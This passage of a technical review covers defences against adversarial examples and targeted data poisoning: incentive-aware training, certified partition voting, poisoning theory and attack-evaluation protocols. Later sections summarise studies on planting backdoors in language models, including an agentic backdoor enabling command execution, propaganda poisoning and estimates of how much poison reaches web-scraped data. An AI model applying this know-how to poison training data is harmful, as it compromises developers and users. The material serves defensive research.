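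$$\min_{f}\; \max_{u \in U}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y,\, f(x+\delta_u))\big], \qquad \delta_u \in \arg\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; u(y,\, f(x+\delta)).$$

Here x is a picture, y is its true label, δ_u is the change made by an attacker with preferences u, and Δ limits the size of that change. The loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. During training, the computer simulates the attack on each picture and adjusts the classifier to withstand it. For changes of category, it only has to simulate the attacker in the table, who wants all eight outcomes, because a classifier that withstands that attacker also withstands one who wants only some of them.

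If U is the set Λ of all possible matrices, the formula describes standard worst-case training, known as adversarial training. Any smaller set gives a problem between that and ordinary training:

$$\min_f \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y, f(x))\big] \;\le\; \min_f \max_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y, f(x+\delta_u))\big] \;\le\; \min_f \max_{u \in \Lambda} \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y, f(x+\delta_u))\big]$$

The result holds if attackers gain nothing from a correct prediction and leave a picture alone when no change would help them. It compares the lowest possible error in three situations. It doesn't guarantee that a classifier trained against U will do better on untouched pictures than one trained against everything.

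Ehrenberg and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has six classes of animals and four of vehicles. Attackers could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet18, a common image network, when the attackers wanted to change the category.

| Training | Untouched pictures | Category-changing attackers | Worst-case attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
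| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Incentive-aware | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |
| Standard adversarial | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |

The gains were smaller against attackers who wanted mistakes within a category, such as a cat classified as a dog. Incentive-aware training reached 52.5% accuracy against them, versus 49.6% for adversarial training. Worst-case attacks mostly cause mistakes within a category, so adversarial training already focuses on those mistakes. Incentive-aware training was slightly less accurate on untouched pictures (78.9% versus 79.8%) and less accurate against worst-case attackers (40.7% versus 45.5%).

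### Does protection against everything cost accuracy?

Adversarial training reduced ResNet18's accuracy on untouched pictures by 13.3 percentage points. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares published robust models with ordinary ones of the same design and also finds that the robust models are substantially less accurate. But one of its four tests limits the total change to a picture instead of the change to each colour value, and on that test some robust models are nearly as accurate as ordinary ones.

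Better training methods may reduce the accuracy penalty without any assumption about motives. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 classifier with more than 85% accuracy on unaltered images and more than 50% under attack. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains ResNet18 against a range of attack strengths and reports 92.1% accuracy on unaltered images and 43.5% under changes of up to 8/255. If the ResNet18 classifier achieves both results without being given the attack strength, worst-case protection now lowers accuracy by about one point, which makes incentive-aware training much less attractive.

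A defender could combine these newer methods with a smaller set of goals. The inequality implies that this would not raise the lowest achievable error, but the remaining benefit could be small. Ehrenberg and colleagues compared their method only with ordinary training and standard adversarial training.

### Do real attackers want only some outcomes?

Ehrenberg and colleagues expect most people who manipulate a model to pursue their own interests, and treat deliberate saboteurs as exceptions. For example, a dishonest employee would try to make a face-recognition system mistake them for a colleague with higher clearance, not lower. In tests where attackers ranked the ten CIFAR-10 classes and wanted pictures classified into higher-ranked ones, incentive-aware training reached 61.0%, compared with 58.5% for adversarial training.

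However, a few saboteurs could do more harm than many self-interested attackers, so whether incentive-aware training is worthwhile depends on how common saboteurs are. In the category-changing experiment, it gained 5.3 points on untouched pictures and lost 12.1 against worst-case attackers. If every mistake counts equally and all other pictures are untouched, it is the better choice when worst-case attackers alter less than about 30% of pictures. The result is much less favourable for mistakes within a category, where it gained 2.9 points against the expected attackers but lost 0.9 on untouched pictures. Even with no worst-case attackers, the expected attackers would have to alter about 24% of all pictures for the gain to make up for the loss, and few systems are attacked that often.

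A saboteur who knows which goals the defender has ruled out as implausible can aim for those. Ehrenberg and colleagues tested this on VGG, another image network, after training it to resist attacks that change an image's category. Attacks aimed at causing mistakes within a category reduced its accuracy to 23.8%, compared with 46.4% for an adversarially trained version.

### Can defenders know which outcomes?

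A defender can sometimes learn an attacker's goals from past attacks. In simulations where the attacker wanted each class to get one particular wrong label, Ehrenberg and colleagues recovered the whole matrix from an ordinary model's mistakes. An adversarially trained model resists many attacks, so its mistakes revealed only 90% of the matrix, but the altered pictures revealed all of it. A real attacker may hide its goals, which the simulated attackers did not do.

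Without such data, the defender has to guess. *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (2019), which studies a related defence, fills its matrix with values that seem plausible. A vague guess may not help much. CIFAR-100 has 20 categories of five classes each, so assuming that the attacker wants to change the category still fills about 95% of the matrix with ones. Training on that assumption raised ResNet18's accuracy against such attackers only from 25.6% to 26.2%, and slightly lowered VGG's.

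The largest reported gain came when the defender knew exactly which label the attacker wanted for each CIFAR-100 class, but this gain is doubtful. ResNet18's accuracy under attack was 76.4%, compared with 50.5% after adversarial training. The same classifier was right about only 53.9% of untouched pictures, and an attack should not make pictures easier to classify. Each class had its own target, so the simulated changes probably gave away the true label, which a real attacker could avoid doing.

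A defender can hedge by training against a random goal some of the time. In tests with one target per class, Ehrenberg and colleagues found that this reduced the losses from a wrong guess. But if the real attacker could have any other goal, the hedged classifier still did worse than an adversarially trained one, even when every goal in training was random. Hedging worked better when the guess was roughly right. Against the attacker who was easiest to resist, a defender who guessed the wrong target but was right that the real target was in another category could match adversarial training by choosing random goals about 70% of the time.

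### Should defenders protect what attackers want?

Even a defender who knows the attackers' goals might do better to consider its own losses. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses a similar matrix, but its entries measure the harm to whoever deploys the model. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) also measures harm, but interprets a zero to mean that an attacker has no significant incentive.

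The outcomes attackers most want are often not the ones that most harm the defender. If a system underrates a good product, a seller who tampers with the photo may correct the mistake, so both sides gain. One attacker who wants an outcome that costs the defender $50,000 matters more than ten who each want one that costs $1,000. A defender therefore needs to estimate both how likely somebody is to attempt an outcome and how much damage it would do. There is still reason to treat outcomes differently, but the case for relying on a matrix of preferences alone is weaker.

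### Poisoning aimed at one input

A preference matrix can describe a poisoner just as well as an evader, but the training method is harder to adapt to poisoning. Ehrenberg and colleagues simulated each evasion attack in seven small steps during training. To simulate a poisoner properly, a defender would have to retrain the model on each version of the poisoned data.

A narrow goal also doesn't make a poisoner weak. Suppose a model has to learn 100 unrelated yes-or-no facts from 10,000 records, 100 for each fact, and always gives the majority answer. By changing 51 records, about 0.5% of the data, a vandal can corrupt one fact and make 1% of the answers wrong. An attacker who knows in advance which question matters can use the same number of changes to corrupt that answer, whichever it is.

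*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. If some rule fits the clean data perfectly, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is proportional to dη. Here η is the share of records the attacker can replace, and d is the VC dimension, the number of independent yes-or-no answers the available rules can represent (100 in the example). If the attacker doesn't know the input in advance, the factor d disappears. For that case, *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) gives a lowest error of about η/(1 − η) for a learner that must choose one fixed rule, and half that for one that can randomise.

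*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) had already shown that any class of rules learnable without an attack remains learnable if the attacker's budget grows more slowly than the data set. If the budget grows in proportion to the data set, an attacker can in some cases push the error to 100%.

One proposed defence is to train on a small random sample. If b of m records are poisoned, a sample of √(m/b) records contains poison with probability at most √(b/m). For a million records with 100 poisoned, the sample is 100 records and the risk is at most 1%, but the defender discards 99.99% of the data. The defence also works only if the attacker doesn't know which records will be drawn. It would suit the 250-document backdoors in language models, except that nobody can train a useful language model on such a small sample.

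When no rule fits the clean data perfectly, the attacker can do more. Suppose 50.5% of applicants with identical files repay their loans, so a lender's model that follows the majority is wrong 49.5% of the time. An attacker who can change 1% of the records, and who knows whether a particular applicant will repay, can always make the majority differ from that applicant's outcome, so the model is wrong about every applicant the attacker targets. Hanneke and colleagues prove that for any learner that doesn't randomise, an attack of this kind can raise the learner's error to at least twice that of the best rule.

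Randomising helps because a small change in a narrow majority then changes the probability of each answer only slightly. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) prove that the best randomised learner limits the extra error to roughly √(dη), where d is the VC dimension and η is the fraction of training examples the attacker can corrupt. This holds even if the attacker sees the learner's random choices. With d = 1 and η = 1%, the extra error is about ten percentage points, compared with about one percentage point if it were proportional to dη.

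### Certified voting

These theorems concern the best possible learners. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, offer a practical method that gives each prediction its own guarantee. The developer divides the training data into k separate parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote. A hash function (a fixed calculation on the record itself) decides which part a record belongs to, so adding or removing one record can change only one vote. If n₁ models vote for the winner and n₂ for the runner-up, the result is safe against

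$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

added or removed records, or sometimes one fewer, depending on how the developer breaks ties. With 35 votes for "dog" and 12 for "cat", for example, an attacker could add any 11 records without changing the answer. The attacker's motive doesn't matter.

The guarantee can reduce accuracy, because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's vote was 70.2% accurate with 50 models, 55.7% with 250 and 44.5% with 1,000. With 50 models, half of the test images had correct answers that were guaranteed not to change if an attacker added or removed up to nine images in the training set of 50,000. On MNIST, which is easier to learn, the vote was 95.9% accurate with 1,200 models, and half of the test images had the same guarantee against up to 448 added or removed images.

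If attackers can change only labels, all the models can safely share the unlabelled images. With this sharing, 1,000 models were 89.0% accurate on CIFAR-10, and their predictions on at least half of the test images withstood 392 changed labels.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting also defends against backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't fool models trained without poisoned data. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), voting tolerates as much poison as any defence could, to within a constant factor, if the paper's conjecture is true and the models learn from as little data as possible.

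Newer work reduces the loss of accuracy. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) starts from a model already trained on images and text, which needs only a few new examples to learn a task. In one test, 96% of its answers were correct and guaranteed to stay so at a poisoning size of 3, and it was the most accurate of the compared methods on clean data. The developer still has to trust the original model. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) deals with data such as citation networks, where dividing the links among more than about 30 models made their vote less accurate than a model that ignored links. Its method restores accuracy to 70–80% in most cases.

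The standard guarantee is also more cautious than necessary, because it assumes that one poisoned record can change a model's vote to anything. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many changed labels each model can withstand. By this calculation, for very wide networks on CIFAR-10, ten models withstood up to 26.5% more changed labels, at the median, than 1,000 models did under the standard calculation.

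*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) limits how far poisoned data can shift training, without using voting. The guaranteed accuracy of an eye-scan classifier fell to that of the original model, before it was trained on the new data, once attackers could mislabel 600 scans in each batch of 6,000.

### Guarantees against chosen outcomes

Voting can also account for what attackers want. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) distinguishes "stability", meaning that poison can't change a language model's output at all, from "validity", meaning that poison can't make it produce a particular harmful output.

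Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request. "Sorry" gets 11 votes, "I" gets eight (for "I can't help") and "Sure" gets one. An attacker can make "I" win by changing only two votes, but this achieves nothing because the model still refuses. To make "Sure" win outright, the attacker has to change seven votes, taking some from each of the other words.

Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 small models on 50,000 examples of an AI agent choosing software tools. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different valid tool. The agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without the extra training. Each reply took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 on a single processor, though running the models in parallel would remove the delay.

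The evidence that a list of harmful outputs improves the guarantee is less clear. In a test with 20 models and seven poisoned examples, plain voting guaranteed stability of the first word for 27–59% of prompts, depending on the language model, and validity for 66–83%. The validity test used less random variation in the replies, which may explain part of the difference. A voting rule that holds a run-off between the leading answers raised stability to 73–85%, above the validity figure for all three language models. As with adversarial training, improving protection against every possible harm helped as much as knowing the attacker's goal, though a defender might be able to combine the two.

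Voting also did better in practice than guaranteed. When Ghitu and Wicker ran a known attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data, its worst-case success rate fell from 48.9% against a single model to 5.7% against voting.

### Choosing between the approaches

A guarantee that holds whatever the attacker wants is the better choice when it reduces accuracy only slightly, as with simple tasks, attacks that can change only labels, or a trusted model that needs only a few new examples. It is also better when attackers could exploit a wrong guess about their goals, or when a single unforeseen outcome would be disastrous. But the guarantee holds only up to a certain amount of poisoned data. When that limit is too low to be useful, as with nine images out of 50,000, the developer may be giving up a lot of accuracy for very little protection.

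Defending against specific outcomes makes more sense when full protection would ruin the model and the developer can list the outcomes that matter. A bank may not know who would poison its payment assistant, but it knows that a transfer to the wrong account is worse than a clumsy sentence. A list based on the bank's own losses gives attackers less room to deceive the bank than one based on the apparent goals of past attackers. The list can still be incomplete, because a guarantee against one harmful sentence, for example, doesn't cover a paraphrase of it.

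The bank can use different approaches for different outputs. It could let the same models vote on everything, calculate a separate guarantee for account numbers and amounts, and have an employee check any transfer where that guarantee is weak.

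## How to test a defence against attackers with goals

The usual test, accuracy on a set of sample inputs, can't show a bank whether the defence of its payment assistant works. Suppose a model gets 95% of 10,000 test inputs right. If an attacker makes it get one more wrong, measured accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points. Accuracy on two random test sets of that size would typically differ by about 0.3 points by chance, and the attacker's input probably isn't in the test set anyway.

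Dangerous planted behaviour doesn't show up in accuracy either. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in language models that would let an attacker run commands on a user's computer. The poisoned versions of their largest model averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean version.

Researchers test a defence by carrying out attacks themselves and reporting the attack success rate. This rate is more useful than accuracy, but it depends heavily on which targets they pick.

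### Nine hundred attacks on planes

Xu and colleagues attacked 100 photographs of planes from CIFAR-10. For each photograph, they tried to make the model give each of the nine wrong labels, for a total of 900 attacks. They ran every attack eight times with different random starting parameters. The attacker could alter 1% of the training images.

The average success rate was 78.94%, but it varied widely between attacks. Of the 900 attacks, 528 (58.67%) worked all eight times. The other 372 had an average success rate of about 49%, and 157 of them (17.44% of all attacks) worked less than 40% of the time.

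An average like this can make a defence look better than it is. Suppose a defence stopped every attack except those 528. The average would fall from 79% to 59%, but an attacker who could choose among the 528 would still succeed every time.

Eight runs per attack is also a small sample. An attack with a true success rate of 90% would succeed in all eight runs 43% of the time, so some of the 528 probably fail sometimes.

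### Estimating difficulty without an attack

A developer can't test every input this way, since a single attack took up to an hour and 40 minutes to compute. Xu and colleagues propose four measures of difficulty that don't require running an attack.

Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is the share of the time that a model gives an input its correct label while it trains on clean data:

$$\text{EPA} = \frac{\text{number of correct predictions}}{M \times N}$$

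Here M is the number of training runs and N the number of passes through the data in each run, with one prediction after every pass. On CIFAR-10 the team used 100 runs of 40 passes, so each image's score comes from 4,000 predictions. If the prediction keeps changing during training, the image probably lies near the boundary between two classes, where a small amount of poison can change its predicted class. The dominant prediction score is the same measure with the model's most frequent prediction in place of the true label, so it also works for unlabelled inputs.

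Both scores ignore which wrong label the attacker wants. The poisoning distance δ takes this into account:

$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : f(x_t;\, w_c - \eta\, g) = y_p\}$$

Here f(x_t; w) is the answer a model with parameters w gives to the input x_t. The vector g is the gradient of the loss at the clean parameters w_c, computed as if the wanted label y_p were correct. Moving the parameters against g is the quickest way to make the model favour that label, and δ is the shortest such step that changes the answer. Computing δ for all nine wrong labels takes 1.3 seconds. The fourth measure is the reachability bound τ, the minimum share of poison needed to reach the shifted parameters.

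In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues compared the 50 highest-EPA images in each class with the 50 lowest. For planes, attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the high-EPA images and 93.83% on the low-EPA ones. In another test, attackers who altered 5% of the data succeeded against ten hard images about as often (73%) as attackers who altered only 0.1% did against ten easy ones (70%).

The finished model's confidence cannot replace EPA. In one comparison, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on high-EPA planes and 91% of the time on planes with slightly lower EPA, yet the model's average confidence was higher for the second group (99.99%, compared with 99.85%).

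However, EPA is much better for finding extreme cases than for ranking ordinary ones. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with the success of the same attack was only −0.14, accounting for about 2% of the variation. For a different attack, the correlation was −0.51. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and only 500 training images for each, EPA sometimes ranked images in the wrong order. In one test, attacks succeeded on 66% of attempts against high-EPA images and 25% against low-EPA ones. δ and τ, the measures that depend on the wanted label, are also sometimes wrong. For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the researchers identified the wrong labels that were easiest and hardest to produce, and both δ and τ put the two in the right order for eight classes.

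Some inputs that EPA marks as vulnerable are ones the model gets wrong even without an attack. Attacks succeeded 99% of the time on one photograph of a car, but clean models had recognised it only 3% of the time during training, so an attacker who wanted any wrong answer for that car would rarely need to attack. All four measures also require a model trained on clean data, and a developer who suspects poisoning may not have one.

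### Hard targets and valuable targets

Xu and colleagues recommend that anyone evaluating an attack report its success on the hardest targets, because success on easy ones is weak evidence of the attack's strength. They advise defenders to rank targets by difficulty too, and to protect the most vulnerable inputs first, for example by inspecting them manually or comparing the answers of several models.

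A new attack should be tested on the hardest targets, but testing a defence on them could be misleading, because a defence that works only on inputs that were already hard to attack adds little protection. If the attacker can choose the target, the defender should test the easiest target that is still worth attacking. A loan applicant can't choose, because only their own application matters to them, so the defender should measure the attack's success rate on that application.

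Among the targets worth attacking, a defender should first protect those with the highest expected loss, which is the chance that an attack succeeds times the defender's own loss if it does. These are not always the most vulnerable targets. Suppose an attacker can redirect a $100 payment with a 95% chance of success, or a $50,000 payment with a 20% chance. The bank's expected loss is $95 for the smaller payment and $10,000 for the larger one, so it should protect the larger one first, even though it is harder to redirect.

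### Counting the labels an attacker must change

For linear classifiers, Gupta and colleagues measure an input's exposure by the number of training labels an attacker would have to change. They prove that finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist, and compute a lower and an upper limit instead. To get the lower limit, they split the training data into small parts, find the minimum for each part and add up the results. To get the upper limit, they add many copies of the input with the label the attacker wants, train a classifier, and count the original records it misclassifies.

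Across 15 datasets, the average upper limit ranged from less than 1% of the labels (for telling handwritten 4s from 0s) to almost a third (for loan records). Exposure again varied greatly between inputs. In census data with 80,136 training records, the lower limit was zero for about 85% of the people tested but above 500 for 5%.

For the loan records, the limits averaged 111 and 3,548 changed labels out of 11,200, so the attack that Gupta and colleagues use as their example seems to require many changes. But when data is messy, the count can be far higher than the number of changes an attacker needs, because it requires a classifier that fits every label after the changes. Suppose the best rule for 1,000 past loans gets 100 of them wrong and rejects a certain applicant, while the best rule that approves the applicant gets 104 wrong. The count is 104, but a lender who uses whichever of these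 two rules makes fewer errors would switch after three well-chosen changes.

Another method in the comparison, which has access to the lender's classifier, found sets averaging only 42 labels to change for the 60% of loan applicants where it gave an answer. These smaller attacks were less reliable, and retraining on the altered labels gave the wanted decision 46% of the time on average. The number of labels is a better guide when a linear rule fits the data almost perfectly, as it probably does for the handwritten digits.

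### Goals in language-model experiments

Researchers who experiment on language models usually plant one behaviour and report how often it appears. To judge the threat, a reader has to ask whether anyone would gain enough from that behaviour to plant it.

An October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, whatever the size of the model. Souly and colleagues tested three behaviours: producing gibberish, switching from English to German, and obeying harmful requests. Hardly any attackers would want a switch to German. Gibberish might suit a vandal, or somebody who wants to stop a chatbot from answering usefully on some subject. More attackers would want a model that obeys harmful requests, but the team planted that behaviour during fine-tuning, and they note that researchers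 know less about how an outsider could poison fine-tuning data. They chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without training the model further. In its own summary, Anthropic calls the backdoors simple and the behaviours low-stakes. The team did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot.

Results for one attacker goal are weak evidence about another. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to make models favour one company over a rival, in pairs such as Boeing and Airbus, which has clear commercial value. Poisoned models with up to 1.3 billion parameters leaned towards the chosen company. Training them to follow instructions weakened the effect, especially in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, while one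 with 709 million kept less than 15%. By contrast, the backdoor that Hu and colleagues tested, which would be valuable to criminals, survived three stages of clean training and worked more often in larger models.

How to count successes also depends on the attacker's goal. Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if at least one of 32 tries worked, because a criminal may need to succeed only once. By that standard, an attack that works in 2% of tries succeeds 48% of the time. A company that pays for favourable mentions would care more about the average answer.

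Most of these experiments put the poison straight into the training set, so they leave out the attacker's work of getting it there. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attempt to post a comment on a random web page has about a 0.13% chance of getting the comment into the training data. Only 3.4% of pages have comments, and developers' filters remove most of those pages. At that rate, getting 250 documents into the data would require attempts on about 190,000 pages. Shifting a preference between companies may take far more. The smallest amount of poison they tested was 0.001% of the training text. For their largest model, that is very roughly 10,000 comments, which would require attempts on about 8 million pages.

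### When clean data strengthens the poison

Souly and colleagues found that adding more clean data made little difference to their attacks, and developers generally expect clean data to weaken poison if it has any effect. But in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where the poison works only after someone adds clean data.

In one experiment, researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of those that didn't.

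Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. The name and the number task always appear together in the poisoned lists, so those lists alone can't separate their effects. The clean lists contain the same task without the name, so training links the German to the name. The clean data therefore has to resemble the poisoned data. When the researchers used general instructions instead of number lists, the German disappeared.

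Poisoned data can have a stronger effect when it is mixed with clean data. In one experiment, the poison was meant to make a chatbot speak German to Michael. In a training set of 30,000 number lists, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and was zero when all of them were. That trait has no commercial value, but the effect also occurred, more weakly, with a harmful trait. Mixing in clean data raised the share of misaligned answers under a certain prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone might therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

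Apart from one small image classifier, the experiments involved fine-tuning two language models with at most 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the same thing happens in larger models or during pretraining. A test can still easily allow for this possibility by training on the suspicious batch together with the data the developer plans to use.

### Attackers who expect the defence

Many tests of defences use an attack designed for an undefended system. In *Attacking and Securing Community Detection*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured what changes when the attacker plans for the defence.

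One paper studies software that divides a network of people into groups according to their links, for example to find fraud rings. The attacker wants to stop the software from grouping certain people together, and can add or remove a few links near them. A money launderer or someone who simply wants privacy might pay for this. The defender then repairs the network by linking people who seem similar and removing links between those who don't. This is a Stackelberg game in which the attacker moves first and anticipates the defender's response.

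One of the paper's measures is the share of all other people who end up in a group with at least one of the attacker's targets. A higher share means the targets are better hidden among other people. The table gives the results for 5,304 researchers linked by joint papers.

| Situation | Share grouped with a target |
|---|---|
| No attack | 34.1% |
| Attack without a defence | 44.9% |
| Same attack with the defence | 35.7% |
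| Attack planned for the defence | 41.0% |

The defence removes about 86% of the effect when tested against the unplanned attack, but only 36% against the planned one. Across the six networks in the study, the planned attack kept 64% to 88% of the effect the original attack had without a defence. On a second measure, which reflects how evenly the targets are spread across groups, it kept 38% to 65%.

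The attacker accepts a weaker effect to be harder to detect. In one example, the most effective way to move a researcher into a different group was to delete a single link, but the defence restored it. An attacker who expected this made two less conspicuous changes, and the defender repaired a different part of the network. The attack worked but used twice the budget.

The defender in this game minimises a technical measure of how much linked people differ, which is only indirectly related to the harm from a missed fraud ring. The results are therefore good evidence that attackers can adapt, but a bank can't use them to judge whether the defence is worth its cost.

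### A test protocol

A developer can combine these lessons in one test. Suppose a lender wants to know whether to screen its training records for false ones.

The lender should first state what the attacker wants and how much it is worth to them. For example, an applicant might value a loan at $4,000 and pay $100 for each false record. Without screening, the attack takes 12 records and works 90% of the time, so the applicant gains 0.9 × $4,000 − $1,200 = $2,400 on average. The lender should also state what the attacker knows. Xu and colleagues let their attacker see the clean training data and the model's design, and they note that attacks based on substitute models do much worse.

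The test must then let the attacker respond to the defence, by redesigning the attack or giving up. Suppose the original attack works only 10% of the time once the lender screens its records. An attacker who knows the screening rule might spend $3,000 on 30 better-disguised records and succeed 60% of the time.

The lender should report these figures separately for each target, along with the number of runs behind them, because the 90% might apply only to borderline applicants. Someone with a 20% chance of success would lose $400 on average by attacking, even without screening, and so is not a threat.

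The results should include both the attacker's and the defender's costs. Attackers' costs vary widely. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), poisoning 0.01% of a set of 400 million web images would cost about $60, or less than a cent per poisoned image, while a convincing false loan history would presumably cost much more. Suppose screening costs the lender $5,000 a month, including the value of the honest records it discards, and each wrongly approved loan costs $8,000.

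Finally, the lender should repeat the test with attackers who have other goals. The table adds a fraud ring that values a loan at $10,000, and it shows each attacker's average gain per attempt.

| | Applicant | Fraud ring |
|---|---|---|
| **No screening** | $2,400 | $7,800 |
| **Screening, original attack** | −$800 | −$200 |
| **Screening, redesigned attack** | −$600 | $3,000 |

If there is one potential attack a month, a lender that doesn't screen loses an average of $7,200 to either attacker. Screening deters the applicant, so the lender pays only the $5,000 for screening. The ring redesigns its attack and continues, so the lender also loses $4,800 to fraud, and the total of $9,800 is more than it would lose without screening. A test that used only the original attack would have suggested that screening stops both attackers.

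The other goals should include some that the lender thinks unlikely, such as a vandal's. Ehrenberg and colleagues found with altered images that a model trained against attackers with one assumed set of preferences can do badly against attackers who want something else.

A lender that can't estimate what a loan is worth to an attacker can report the break-even value, above which an attack is profitable. Without screening, that value is $1,200/0.9, or about $1,333. With screening and a redesigned attack, it is $3,000/0.6, or $5,000. Screening therefore deters attackers who value a loan between $1,333 and $5,000, and the lender has to judge how many of its potential attackers are in that range.
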